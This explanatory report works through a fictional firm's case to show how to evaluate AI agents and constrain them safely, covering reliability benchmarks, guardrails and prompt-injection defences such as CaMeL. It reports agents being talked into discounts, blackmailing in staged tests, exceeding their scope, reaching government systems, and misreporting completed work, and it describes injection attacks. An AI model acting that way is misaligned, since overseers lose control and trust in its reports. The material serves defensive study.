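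Examples from a public test can also end up in the material an agent is given, a problem that a company's private test avoids. In December 2025, Princeton HAL withdrew one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test.

### What repetition does to a success rate

Errors at single steps add up, as they did over the five steps of an ordinary message. If a quotation takes twelve steps that each go right 98% of the time, and failures are again independent, the chance that the whole quotation is right is

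$$0.98^{12} \approx 0.78$$

More than one quotation in five contains a mistake. This is true even if the steps are not independent, as long as each step has a 98% chance of succeeding when every earlier step was right. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would get more than 78% of quotations right.

Repeated trials work the same way. If the agent does a task correctly 90% of the time and the trials are independent, it succeeds in all of eight trials with probability

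$$0.9^{8} \approx 0.43$$

This applies to one task, or a set of equally hard tasks. If the agent instead always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, its average is still 90%, but it succeeds in all eight trials on 90% of the tasks. For any mixture of easy and hard tasks with a 90% average, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all eight trials lies between 43% and 90%.

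If customers send each kind of task equally often, both agents make the same number of mistakes. But the second is much easier to manage, because Tarnbeck can find the kind of task that always fails and give it to an employee.

### Results for 2026 models

The best recent evidence comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, developed at Microsoft, has 507 tasks in retail, travel booking, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. Each model attempted every task 20 times. A program then checked the final records and failed any attempt with a missing, wrong or extra change.

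The table compares three of these results with the older one for GPT-4o. The last column shows what the all-trials figure would be if every task were equally hard and the trials were independent.

| Model and test | One trial | All trials | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 61% | 25% (8 trials) | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Microsoft's tasks | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 trials) | 0.03% |
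| Kimi K3, Microsoft's tasks | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 trials) | under 0.01% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Microsoft's tasks | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 trials) | under 0.01% |

The real figures are far above those in the last column because tasks differ in difficulty. Opus 5 completed nearly half of the tasks correctly on every attempt. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but on more than three quarters of them it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A buyer would therefore learn very little from one successful demonstration of that model.

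Progress has been fast but uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.1% on a single trial, less than half of Opus 5's score. But GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3%, below the older GPT-5.4 at 65.4%. Results also vary widely by industry. Opus 4.6 completed 68.6% of the retail tasks and 8.3% of the insurance tasks, so a good score in one industry is weak evidence of how a model will do in another. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a different test of work in company systems, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 first with 51.1%.

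Most failures in the Microsoft study began when a tool returned an error or a search found nothing, and the agent did not recover. In 2.0% of Opus 5's failures, the main problem was that the agent completed a change that left the records wrong. That is about 0.7% of all its attempts, or about four a day for a company that handles 600 messages a day, if the work were similar. The true number of bad records could be higher, because some agents carried on after a tool error as if the action had succeeded. The simulated customers were also cooperative and never changed their goal.

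### Project Vend

Real customers haggle. In early 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and some free goods, and it sold metal cubes below cost because it quoted prices without researching them. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic staff, who were offered 25% off, made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

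Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and more tools, including a CRM and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Because the company changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, it is unclear how much each change helped.

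Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Tarnbeck should therefore be wary of replacing its sales manager with a copy of its sales agent.

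The Wall Street Journal then tried the shop in its newsroom for three weeks. According to the article, as carried by To Vima, one journalist cited a fake company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging, and every price dropped to zero. The shop lost more than $1,000. The improved version resisted for a while, but then a reporter produced forged board papers and both agents accepted them.

These customers were trying to break the agent, and Anthropic says the model had fewer guardrails than the one it sells. Still, customers caused the first losses by asking repeatedly, without forging anything. Tarnbeck's customers will ask too, and one who claims that a salesperson promised 10% last year may be lying, mistaken or right.

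Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. Rent for that period comes to $30,000, and many new shops lose money at first, so the loss is weak evidence about the agent. Luna's other mistakes are more relevant here. It posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel, and *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it forgot a staff policy it had written.

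The evidence from these shops is anecdotal, and there are few independent studies of how often AI support agents handle real cases correctly. Vendors often quote the share of cases that an agent closes without human help, but a case can also close because the customer gave up. Studies of support staff who receive suggestions from a model don't show how often an agent would be right on its own, because a person decides what to send.

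### A test for Tarnbeck's agent

Tarnbeck therefore has to measure its own agent, and its old mail is the best test material. It could draw 300 messages at random from the past year and add 100 chosen because mistakes on them would be expensive, such as address changes and requests for past orders. The random messages give the everyday error rate, and the chosen ones cover cases that a random sample would mostly miss. Some messages should be incomplete, and an employee should play the customer and answer the agent's questions.

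During the test, the agent works on a copy of the CRM and can't send real email. For each case, two employees agree beforehand on what the records should contain at the end and what the reply must include or leave out. A program compares the records before and after the agent's work. Any unexpected change counts as a failure, however good the reply is. The same employees should score how staff handled these cases at the time, because an agent with a 2% error rate may be better than staff with a 4% error rate.

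Each randomly selected message needs perhaps 5 runs and each deliberately chosen one needs 20. That makes 3,500 runs, about as many as the messages Tarnbeck receives in six days. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. Tarnbeck must restore the CRM and the notes file before every run, or notes from one run will influence the next.

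The last step is to weight the errors by cost. With invented figures that add up to the 0.5% error rate, the result might look like this:

| Error | Share of messages | Errors per day | Cost of each | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfiled lead or clumsy wording | 0.40% | 2.4 | $2 | $5 |
| Unsuitable discount | 0.06% | 0.36 | $200 | $72 |
| Wrong delivery address | 0.03% | 0.18 | $1,500 | $270 |
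| Disclosure to the wrong customer | 0.01% | 0.06 | $20,000 | $1,200 |

Disclosures make up 2% of the errors but 78% of the cost. Removing every misfiled lead would cut the error rate by four fifths but save Tarnbeck $5 a day.

The total is useful for comparing two versions of the agent, but it is a poor pass mark because savings on discounts could hide an increase in disclosures. *Agent Reliability Profiles* keeps its measures separate for a similar reason and sets minimum results before the runs begin. Tarnbeck could likewise set a maximum rate for each row before its own runs.

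For disclosures, however, the test is too small to show that the agent meets a limit of 0.01%. If none occurred in the 1,500 runs on random messages, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2% (at 95% confidence), which is more than one disclosure a day. That figure treats the five runs of each message as independent. If they tend to give the same result, the evidence is closer to 300 cases, and the true rate could be as high as about 1%. Tarnbeck would be better protected if the harness confined each search to the sender's own account, and it could then use the test to check that this restriction works.

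## Checking approvals and scope across a whole workflow

An accurate and polite reply can still break one of Tarnbeck's rules. Sending the dairy a quotation for four pumps is routine work, but if the quotation includes a 15% discount that the sales manager has not approved, it should not go out. The final step looks the same whether or not the manager has approved the discount, because the agent calls the email tool with a draft and an address in both cases.

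The difference is in the workflow state, the facts that earlier steps established. These facts matter for more than approvals. To judge whether Tarnbeck can afford a discount, the agent might look up what the company pays for the pump and copy the figure into its draft. If the figure stays in the email, the dairy learns Tarnbeck's margin. Someone who checks only the email can't tell whether the "$640" beside the pump is the list price or the cost price.

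Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one, even when nobody is cheating. If the dairy asks for a discount twice, a week apart, and the agent takes 8% off the same quotation each time, each discount is under the 10% cap. Together they come to $1 - 0.92^2$, or about 15.4%, which needed the manager's approval.

In the notation from Xu's survey, the verifiers $\mathcal{V}$ receive the proposed action $\tilde{a}_t$ and nothing else. To catch these cases they also need the state, $s_t$:

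$$\hat{a}_t = \text{Validate}(\mathcal{V}, \tilde{a}_t, s_t)$$

### LatentRiskBench

In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much a checker misses without the state. They wrote 100 histories of office work in which the agent's last action breaks a company policy, and paired each with a harmless history that ends in the same action. In one pair, the agent publishes a spring-sale update to a product page, and only the harmless history contains the required approval.

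The 100 cases divide equally among four reasons why an ordinary action can be a violation:

| Reason | Example from the study | Equivalent at Tarnbeck |
|---|---|---|
| Information has accumulated | A form for a marketing partner combines customers' identities with their purchases | A quotation contains cost prices |
| The destination is wrong | An order notice goes to someone other than the verified contact | The dairy's prices go to its competitor |
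| Authorisation is missing | A product update goes live before review | A 15% discount goes out without approval |
| The goal has shifted | An agent asked to change a banner also saves another shop setting | An agent asked to correct a phone number also changes the credit limit |

Two checkers then judged the same final actions against the same policies. The first saw the action alone, including its arguments and visible content. The second also received the user's request $I$, the earlier steps with their results $h_{<t}$, and facts from the surrounding systems $c_t$, such as approval records and labels on sensitive data. From these it had to reconstruct the state before giving a verdict:

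$$s_t = R(I, h_{<t}, c_t)$$

The function $R$ is a language model, GPT-4o mini in the main tests. In a single call, it writes out the relevant facts and then decides whether the action would break a policy.

The checker given only the action caught 9 of the 100 violations, and the one that reconstructed the state caught 96. The second checker also passed 94% of the harmless twins, so it wasn't just flagging everything. Both checkers caught all 24 violations in a control group where the action alone was enough to identify the violation, such as sending a confidential file to an outside address.

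Four other models gave similar results, catching 88% to 97% of violations with the state and 7% to 13% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most but also flagged 18% of the harmless twins.

False alarms matter more in daily use than in the test, because most of Tarnbeck's replies break no rule. If 12 of its 600 daily replies broke a rule, a checker with GPT-4o mini's rates would catch 11 or 12 of them but also stop about 35 of the other 588, so about three in four alarms would be false. Ordinary replies would probably set off fewer false alarms, since the researchers built the twins to resemble violations.

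### What ordinary guardrails miss

Cong and colleagues also tested guardrails, which are programs that block or correct an agent's actions, using several measures. The conventional one, the outcome violation rate, is the share of risky workflows whose result breaches policy, according to a judge. Residual risk is the share of risky workflows in which a violation remains despite the guardrail, according to the checker that reconstructs the state. Task success is the share of harmless workflows that the agent can still complete.

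| Guardrail | Outcome violation rate | Residual risk where the action reveals the violation | Residual risk where only the state reveals it | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keyword filter | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3, a content moderation model | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Rules for single steps | 0.10 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rules that read the history | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
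| Language model judging the current action | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| GuardAgent, a model that reasons over the history | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.94 |

Rules for single steps cut the outcome violation rate from 0.87 to 0.10 but stopped none of the violations that depend on the state. A company that tracked only the outcome violation rate would think it had nearly solved the problem. Access to the history helped little by itself, since the rules that read it still left 92% of these state-dependent violations. GuardAgent did best and left 39%.

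The study's ranking of the guardrails is more trustworthy than its exact figures, some of which are hard to reconcile. A model judging single actions stopped a third of the state-dependent violations in this comparison, although the action-only checker had caught only 9%. The study also reports an overall residual risk for each guardrail, but those totals add up only if the state-dependent cases count as about 24 cases instead of 100.

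### Four weeks of a marketing agent

The researchers then applied the checker to four weeks of logs from an agent in use at an unnamed e-commerce company. The agent drafts promotional emails, reads sales figures and customer data, and passes campaigns to an outside marketing platform. It completed 92% of its tasks, and the conventional measure found violations in 8%. Residual risk was 0.61. In a typical case, the agent had included internal pricing information in a draft and was about to pass the draft to the outside platform.

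The researchers replayed each flagged action in an isolated copy of the system and counted it only if it violated fixed rules there, so the 0.61 doesn't rest on one model's judgment alone. The study defines residual risk as a share of risky workflows, so the figure doesn't mean that 61% of everything the agent did broke the rules. The paper doesn't give the number of workflows or actions in the audit, so readers can't tell how large the sample was. The checker ran after the fact and blocked nothing, so the audit doesn't show how staff would have coped with its alarms.

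Each check took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost about $0.0028. One check in twenty took longer than 1.9 seconds. Tarnbeck could check all 600 of its daily replies for $1.68, whereas an employee would need ten hours to read them. Cong and colleagues suggest checking actions with outside effects before they happen, and checking internal actions later or by sampling.

### How much the 0.09 proves

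The action-only checker was almost bound to fail, because the researchers included a case in the main set only if neither the final action nor any single earlier step revealed the violation. They acknowledge that this design accounts for part of the difficulty, and that the gap between the checkers does not measure how common such violations are in real work.

The 0.96 is more informative because it shows that a model given the right records can usually combine them. But the checker received those records ready-made, including approvals and labels for sensitive data. If Tarnbeck keeps its cost prices in an unlabelled spreadsheet, the checker may be unable to identify $640 as confidential.

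With only 100 cases, the true detection rate could be between 90% and 98% (at 95% confidence), and each of the four reasons has just 25 cases.

The researchers also used a language model to identify violations, so they checked its verdicts against human judgement. Two annotators labelled 148 cases without seeing the model's verdicts. On the state-dependent cases, the model found 92% of the violations the annotators had identified and cleared 92% of the cases they considered harmless. Agreement was a little higher across all the cases. This is decent support for the labels, though the annotators judged the same tidy histories and policies as the model, and a real company's rules are often contradictory or unwritten.

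Other tests of agents rarely cover these violations. By the researchers' count, the workflow state determines whether an action is a violation in only 30 of the 3,057 risky items in ST-WebAgentBench, a safety test for web agents, and in 1 of 27 in AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's agent respects approvals.

Some of these checks don't need a model. Ordinary software can reliably add up the discounts on a quotation and compare the total with the approval on record. A model is more useful where the facts are in free text, such as a paragraph from which a reader could infer how far Tarnbeck would lower its price.

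### One agent in several roles

Companies have long protected sensitive transactions through separation of duties, where no single person controls every step. For example, the employee who enters a supplier's bank details doesn't approve payments to that supplier. An employee who wants to steal then needs an accomplice, and a second person can catch honest mistakes.

At Tarnbeck, a salesperson proposes a large discount and the sales manager approves it by ticking a field in the CRM. The agent takes the salesperson's role but uses the old newsletter account, which can edit every record, including that field. If a customer writes that the manager has already agreed to a 15% discount, the agent might tick the field itself and send the quotation. A check for the tick would then pass, even though no second person had seen the discount.

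Splitting the roles between two agents restores the separation only if each agent has its own permissions. Even then, two agents running on the same model can make the same mistake, as Anthropic found when it added a second agent to act as chief executive over its shopkeeping agent.

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with separate roles. Its benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent has its own login, and the company's systems reject calls outside that agent's role. In 200 of the 300 tasks, the agents change records, for example by updating a support case and then scheduling a meeting about it. In the other 100, finance, legal or procurement agents decide on requests under written policies.

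DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 62.0% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.7% and GPT-5.4 completed 42.3%. With the stronger models, agents often did their own part correctly more than 80% of the time, but the work failed in the handoffs between agents. Across all models, in three-stage workflows, the first stage was correct in 77.3% of runs, the first two in 61.4% and all three in 24.5%.

Many handovers failed because an agent never passed the work on, or passed it on without what the next agent needed. Agents often asked a colleague to update an article without including the new text. Timing also caused problems, as when one agent asked the tester to change a file in a code branch that the agent had not yet created.

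Written roles did not stop some agents from attempting work assigned to another role. One agent sent an email and booked a meeting, as instructed, then tried to update an article that belonged to another role. The update failed because the agent had not been given access to the necessary tools. In another case, a developer agent created a checklist file that the tester was supposed to create. It could do this because both roles had access to the code system, and the tester's own step then failed because the file already existed.

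An error in the state can also spread when one agent hands work to another. Several models were asked to update an existing incident. They searched for it with the wrong kind of identifier, concluded that it didn't exist and created a new one. In one run, the other agents then linked an article and a personnel case to the new record, so both referred to the wrong incident.

The approval agents would be poor substitutes for Tarnbeck's sales manager. The best model decided 80% of single requests correctly, but no model completed more than 40% of the multi-stage approval tasks.

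The benchmark is a simulation with only 60 multi-stage tasks. It measures how often the agents finish the work, not how many violations separate roles prevent. Yu and colleagues report no run in which one agent held every permission, so it is unknown how much separating the roles reduces task completion. Even so, a deployer that splits work between agents should expect to test the handovers as carefully as the agents.

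### Agents that exceed their authority unprompted

An agent may also exceed its authority when no attacker has misled it and it has all the facts it needs. Suppose the CRM blocks the dairy's order for exceeding the credit limit. The agent's instructions forbid it to change credit limits, but its account has permission to, and raising the limit would let it complete the order. In a mild case from the terminal-agent study, an agent that lacked the right tool wrote its own script on the server.

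In June 2025, Anthropic described the best-known early experiments, in which an email agent at a simulated company read messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In some runs, models from several developers, including Anthropic, threatened to expose the affair unless he dropped the plan, although nobody had told them to. Critics called the scenario contrived, with some reason, since the researchers had placed the compromising emails where the agent would read them and left it few milder options. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The experiments showed that models could behave this way, but not how often an agent in a sales department would.

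The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026), and OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation". Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model also did not accurately disclose what it had done.

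The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was less likely to stop before completing a job, but that it could continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence and safety. Deployers face the same problem, because an agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use to Tarnbeck, but a more persistent one may try to work around a missing approval as if it were another error.

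OpenAI's decision is better evidence than a staged blackmail scenario because the company gave up a planned product launch. But the tests were internal, and these reports give no figure for how often the model exceeded its scope.

Evidence about the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggests that telling a model its limits is not enough. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated cyber tests with OpenAI's standard safeguards off and found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*, summarising a Live Science article, gives a second-hand account of a case outside the laboratory. It says an OpenAI agent given the harmless task of researching Australian health spending met obstacles in its search and gained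 access to several government systems.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A company that switches to a new version should repeat its own scope tests, because GPT-6.1 had become more capable but worse at staying within scope.

An agent that misreports its own work also undermines the check on workflow state. In EntCollabBench, one agent failed to create a calendar event and left the failure out of its final summary. Another claimed to have reassigned a case when the record had not changed. A checker that relied on such summaries would get the workflow's state wrong, so it should read the systems' own records.

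### Testing the rules for Tarnbeck's quotations

Tarnbeck can start by listing, for each rule, the fact that decides whether an action is allowed and a source for that fact that the agent can't alter:

| Rule | Deciding fact | Where the check reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts above 10% need approval | The total discount on the quotation, and the manager's approval of that total | CRM fields that the agent's account can't edit |
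| Quotations contain no cost prices | Which records the agent opened while writing the draft | The harness's log of tool calls |
| Prices go only to the customer concerned | Whether the address belongs to that customer's account | The contact list as it stood before the run |
| Changes stay within the request | Which fields the agent is about to change | A comparison of the record with the proposed version |

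The third row refers to the earlier contact list because the agent can add contacts. If it referred to the current list, the agent could register a stranger's address under the dairy's account and then pass the check.

Tarnbeck can then test the checks with pairs like those in LatentRiskBench. For each rule, it might take 15 past quotations and write two histories for each quotation, one that complies and one that doesn't, both ending in the same action. Running all 120 histories at $0.0028 per check would cost about 34 cents, so nearly all the expense is in writing them. Even if the checks catch all 60 violations, their true miss rate could be as high as about 5% (at 95% confidence). The 60 compliant histories show how often the checks would delay a legitimate quotation.

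Some of the pairs should include an approval that no longer applies. Suppose the manager approves 15% off four pumps, and the dairy then raises its order to forty. The approval field is still ticked and the discount is still 15%, but the manager never agreed to a discount worth ten times as much. The approval record therefore has to identify which version of the quotation the manager saw.

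## Limiting what a mistaken or misled agent can do

Some errors and attacks will get past whatever checks Tarnbeck adds. Even the best result for browser agents is consistent with a breach rate of about 2%, and Tarnbeck's agent reads 600 messages a day. The design therefore has to limit the harm from a bad decision, whether the agent made a mistake or followed planted text.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the worst outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. Tarnbeck's agent could email customer records to a stranger without needing anyone's approval. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised designers to put fixed safeguards around the model, for example by denying privileged tools to a model that reads email from outsiders.

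### Permissions for records, fields and tasks

Most CRM systems let an administrator set permissions by record type and by field. Tarnbeck could give the agent its own account that can read orders and support cases but not credit limits. The account could edit a phone number but not the field where the sales manager approves discounts. If the agent tried to raise a credit limit, the CRM would block the change.

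These permissions still cover every customer, although each message usually concerns only one. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials tied to a task, with a separate check at the system the action affects. When the dairy writes, the harness could request a credential that opens only the dairy's account and expires after ten minutes. The harness picks the account, so planted text can't widen the search. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, likewise says in its 2025 entry on "excessive agency" that the downstream system, rather than the model, should decide whether an action is allowed.

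Narrow permissions take work to maintain and sometimes block legitimate requests. If the dairy buys a creamery and asks for both sites' orders, the agent can't answer until an employee links the accounts.

Such rules can also block useful work. Progent, a research system, checks every tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Progent with a small model on part of AgentDojo. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack aimed at the model that writes the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers' company builds agent security tools, and they tried only one tailored attack. Tarnbeck's rules should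 block less useful work and need fewer model calls, because an administrator can write them once for work that repeats every day.

Permissions can also allow an action that isn't part of the agent's job. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract.

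### Separating the agent that reads from the one that acts

Tarnbeck could also divide the work. A model with no tools would read the dairy's email and fill in a form with the request type (chosen from a fixed list), product code, quantity and date. Ordinary software would check the form, and a second agent would act on it without seeing the email. Xu recommends a related split, in which a planner proposes the steps and an executor carries them out under stricter permissions.

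How well this works depends on what the form's fields can contain. A stranger can lie about the quantity, but a number such as 400 can't contain an instruction for the second agent to email someone. A field for "other remarks" could contain one, and the split would then achieve little. Without that field, however, the form has no place for a customer's comment that the plant is moving to Austria. Tarnbeck could keep the remarks and show them only to employees.

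### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops this separation further. Suppose Tarnbeck's sales manager asks an agent to send the dairy's latest quotation to the address given in the dairy's last email. Using the design as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the agent would work as follows:

1. A privileged model sees the manager's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address, fetches the quotation and sends it.
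2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before the quotation goes out, a policy written in code checks the labels. The address came from an outsider's email, so the policy can refuse to send or ask the manager.

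Text planted in the email can change the address but can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email. The labels are there to catch the false address. They also carry over to anything the program computes from a labelled value. Nikolaou and colleagues rank sources from most to least trusted and give each result the rank of its least trusted input:

$$\text{prov}(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)) = \max_i \, \text{prov}(x_i)$$

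A higher value means less trust, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document counts as untrusted.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Its threat model excludes attacks that only mislead a reader, such as a planted document that distorts a summary. CaMeL's developers also showed that information can leak indirectly, for example when an attacker causes an error that occurs only if a private value meets some condition.

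CaMeL labels whatever the user types as trusted, and its later labels depend on that first one. If the manager pastes a customer's email into the request, CaMeL treats any text planted in the email as the manager's own.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an assessment for companies, objected that CaMeL's plans are hard to verify in advance because they are written in a form of Python. CaMeLoT addresses part of this problem. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and checks the diagram before any tool runs. A rule might be

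$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{call\_send\_direct\_message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient\_trusted})$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path". If some path breaks the rule, the privileged model sees that path and can rewrite the plan.

The tests of CaMeLoT also show how often such policies block harmless work. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT each blocked 17 of 97 tasks and failed another 22. The researchers attribute the failures to poor plans, which a stronger model would probably improve. A stronger model might not help with the blocked tasks, because many requests depend on an address or an amount in someone else's message.

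Combining several protected agents can also undo the protection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled the text as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

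The remedy is to pass trusted instructions and untrusted values between agents separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Separating the channels made little difference on this benchmark, but the applicant example shows that the gap it closes is real. For the same reason, if Tarnbeck splits its agent in two, the reading agent should pass on form fields rather than a paragraph.

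### When the outsider's text is the request

CaMeL's design suits the manager's request but not most of Tarnbeck's work, where no trusted person asks for anything. The request is the dairy's email, and the agent can't plan its steps until it has read that email. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for these defences. The usual answer is to ask a person to approve the action, which brings back the burden of human review.

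*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, so a defence can score well on AgentDojo by keeping to its first plan. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require new planning, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in on a checkout page.

| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
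|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT, which can revise its plan | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

The completion figures come from runs without attacks. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks. Li and colleagues made the test harsher by telling the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so nobody could approve a step that the plan had left out. The test also used a standard attack and mostly older models, so the attack figures are weak evidence about current models.

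The same difficulty arises with browser agents, which normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still place a fake cookie notice in an advertisement and steer the agent down a branch meant for real ones. Losing that much performance would be a serious drawback for Tarnbeck's warranty claims, which agents already struggle to finish.

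Tarnbeck's ordinary mail is more predictable than AgentDyn's tasks. Most of it probably falls into a few types, such as price requests, order queries and changes of address. A programmer can write a fixed sequence of steps for each type and let the model choose the type and fill in the details. An attacker could then make the agent pick the wrong sequence but not make it invent a new one. Messages that fit no type would go to an employee. If those were a third of the mail, the agent would be much less useful, so Tarnbeck should sort a month of old messages by type before committing to this design.

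### Outbound channels and the Rule of Two

When an existing customer writes, the harness should send the model's reply only to an address already registered on that customer's account, without letting the model choose the recipient. The CRM should display the agent's summaries as plain text so that no image or link can load from them. This is safer than filtering links, since the SalesBleed attack got past Salesforce's filter.

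This is less convenient for the dairy, because it can no longer have a copy sent to a new colleague without an employee's help. Data can also still leak by email, because planted text can get it into a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a simple test for such combinations. It lists three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
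- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these three within one session, meaning a run that starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

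The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for theft, but its third property also includes changing records, so the rule covers attacks like the Einstein demonstration.

Tarnbeck's agent has all three properties, so under the rule it shouldn't answer mail unattended. For new leads, removing its access to customer data is enough, which leaves [A] and [C]. Support emails are harder because the agent has to read the message, look up the customer's orders and reply. Meta's example of an email assistant allows [A] and [B] if the agent can send messages only to trusted recipients. If Tarnbeck limits both the search and the reply to the dairy's own account, text planted in the dairy's email can mostly expose only the dairy's data, and only to the dairy. A strict reader might still count three properties, and Tarnbeck has to decide whether a registered customer is a "trusted recipient".

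Starting a new session doesn't help if text from the old one carries over. If the notes file still contains a sentence from last week's lead, today's run has property [A] again, even if today's message comes from the sales manager. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It would also have to lose the ability to edit records, because the web page's text is still in its context.

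Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't deal with ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, and that some background processes fit it badly because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. An agent that answers 600 messages a day comes close to being one of these processes.

### Limits on amounts and rates

Tarnbeck can cap the size of an action and how often it happens. If one wrong action costs at most $c$, the harness allows $r$ such actions an hour and nobody notices for $T$ hours, the loss is at most

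$$L_{\max} = c \cdot r \cdot T$$

Suppose the largest discount the agent can give is worth $500 and the harness allows ten discounts an hour. If an attack begins when the office closes and staff return 16 hours later, Tarnbeck could lose $80,000. Cutting the overnight rate to two an hour reduces this to $16,000. A cap of $3,000 on each day's discounts would limit the loss to $21,000 even if nobody noticed for a week.

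Similar limits can apply to reading. Handling an ordinary support email should never require more than one customer's records, so the harness can stop the run if the agent requests a second customer's records.

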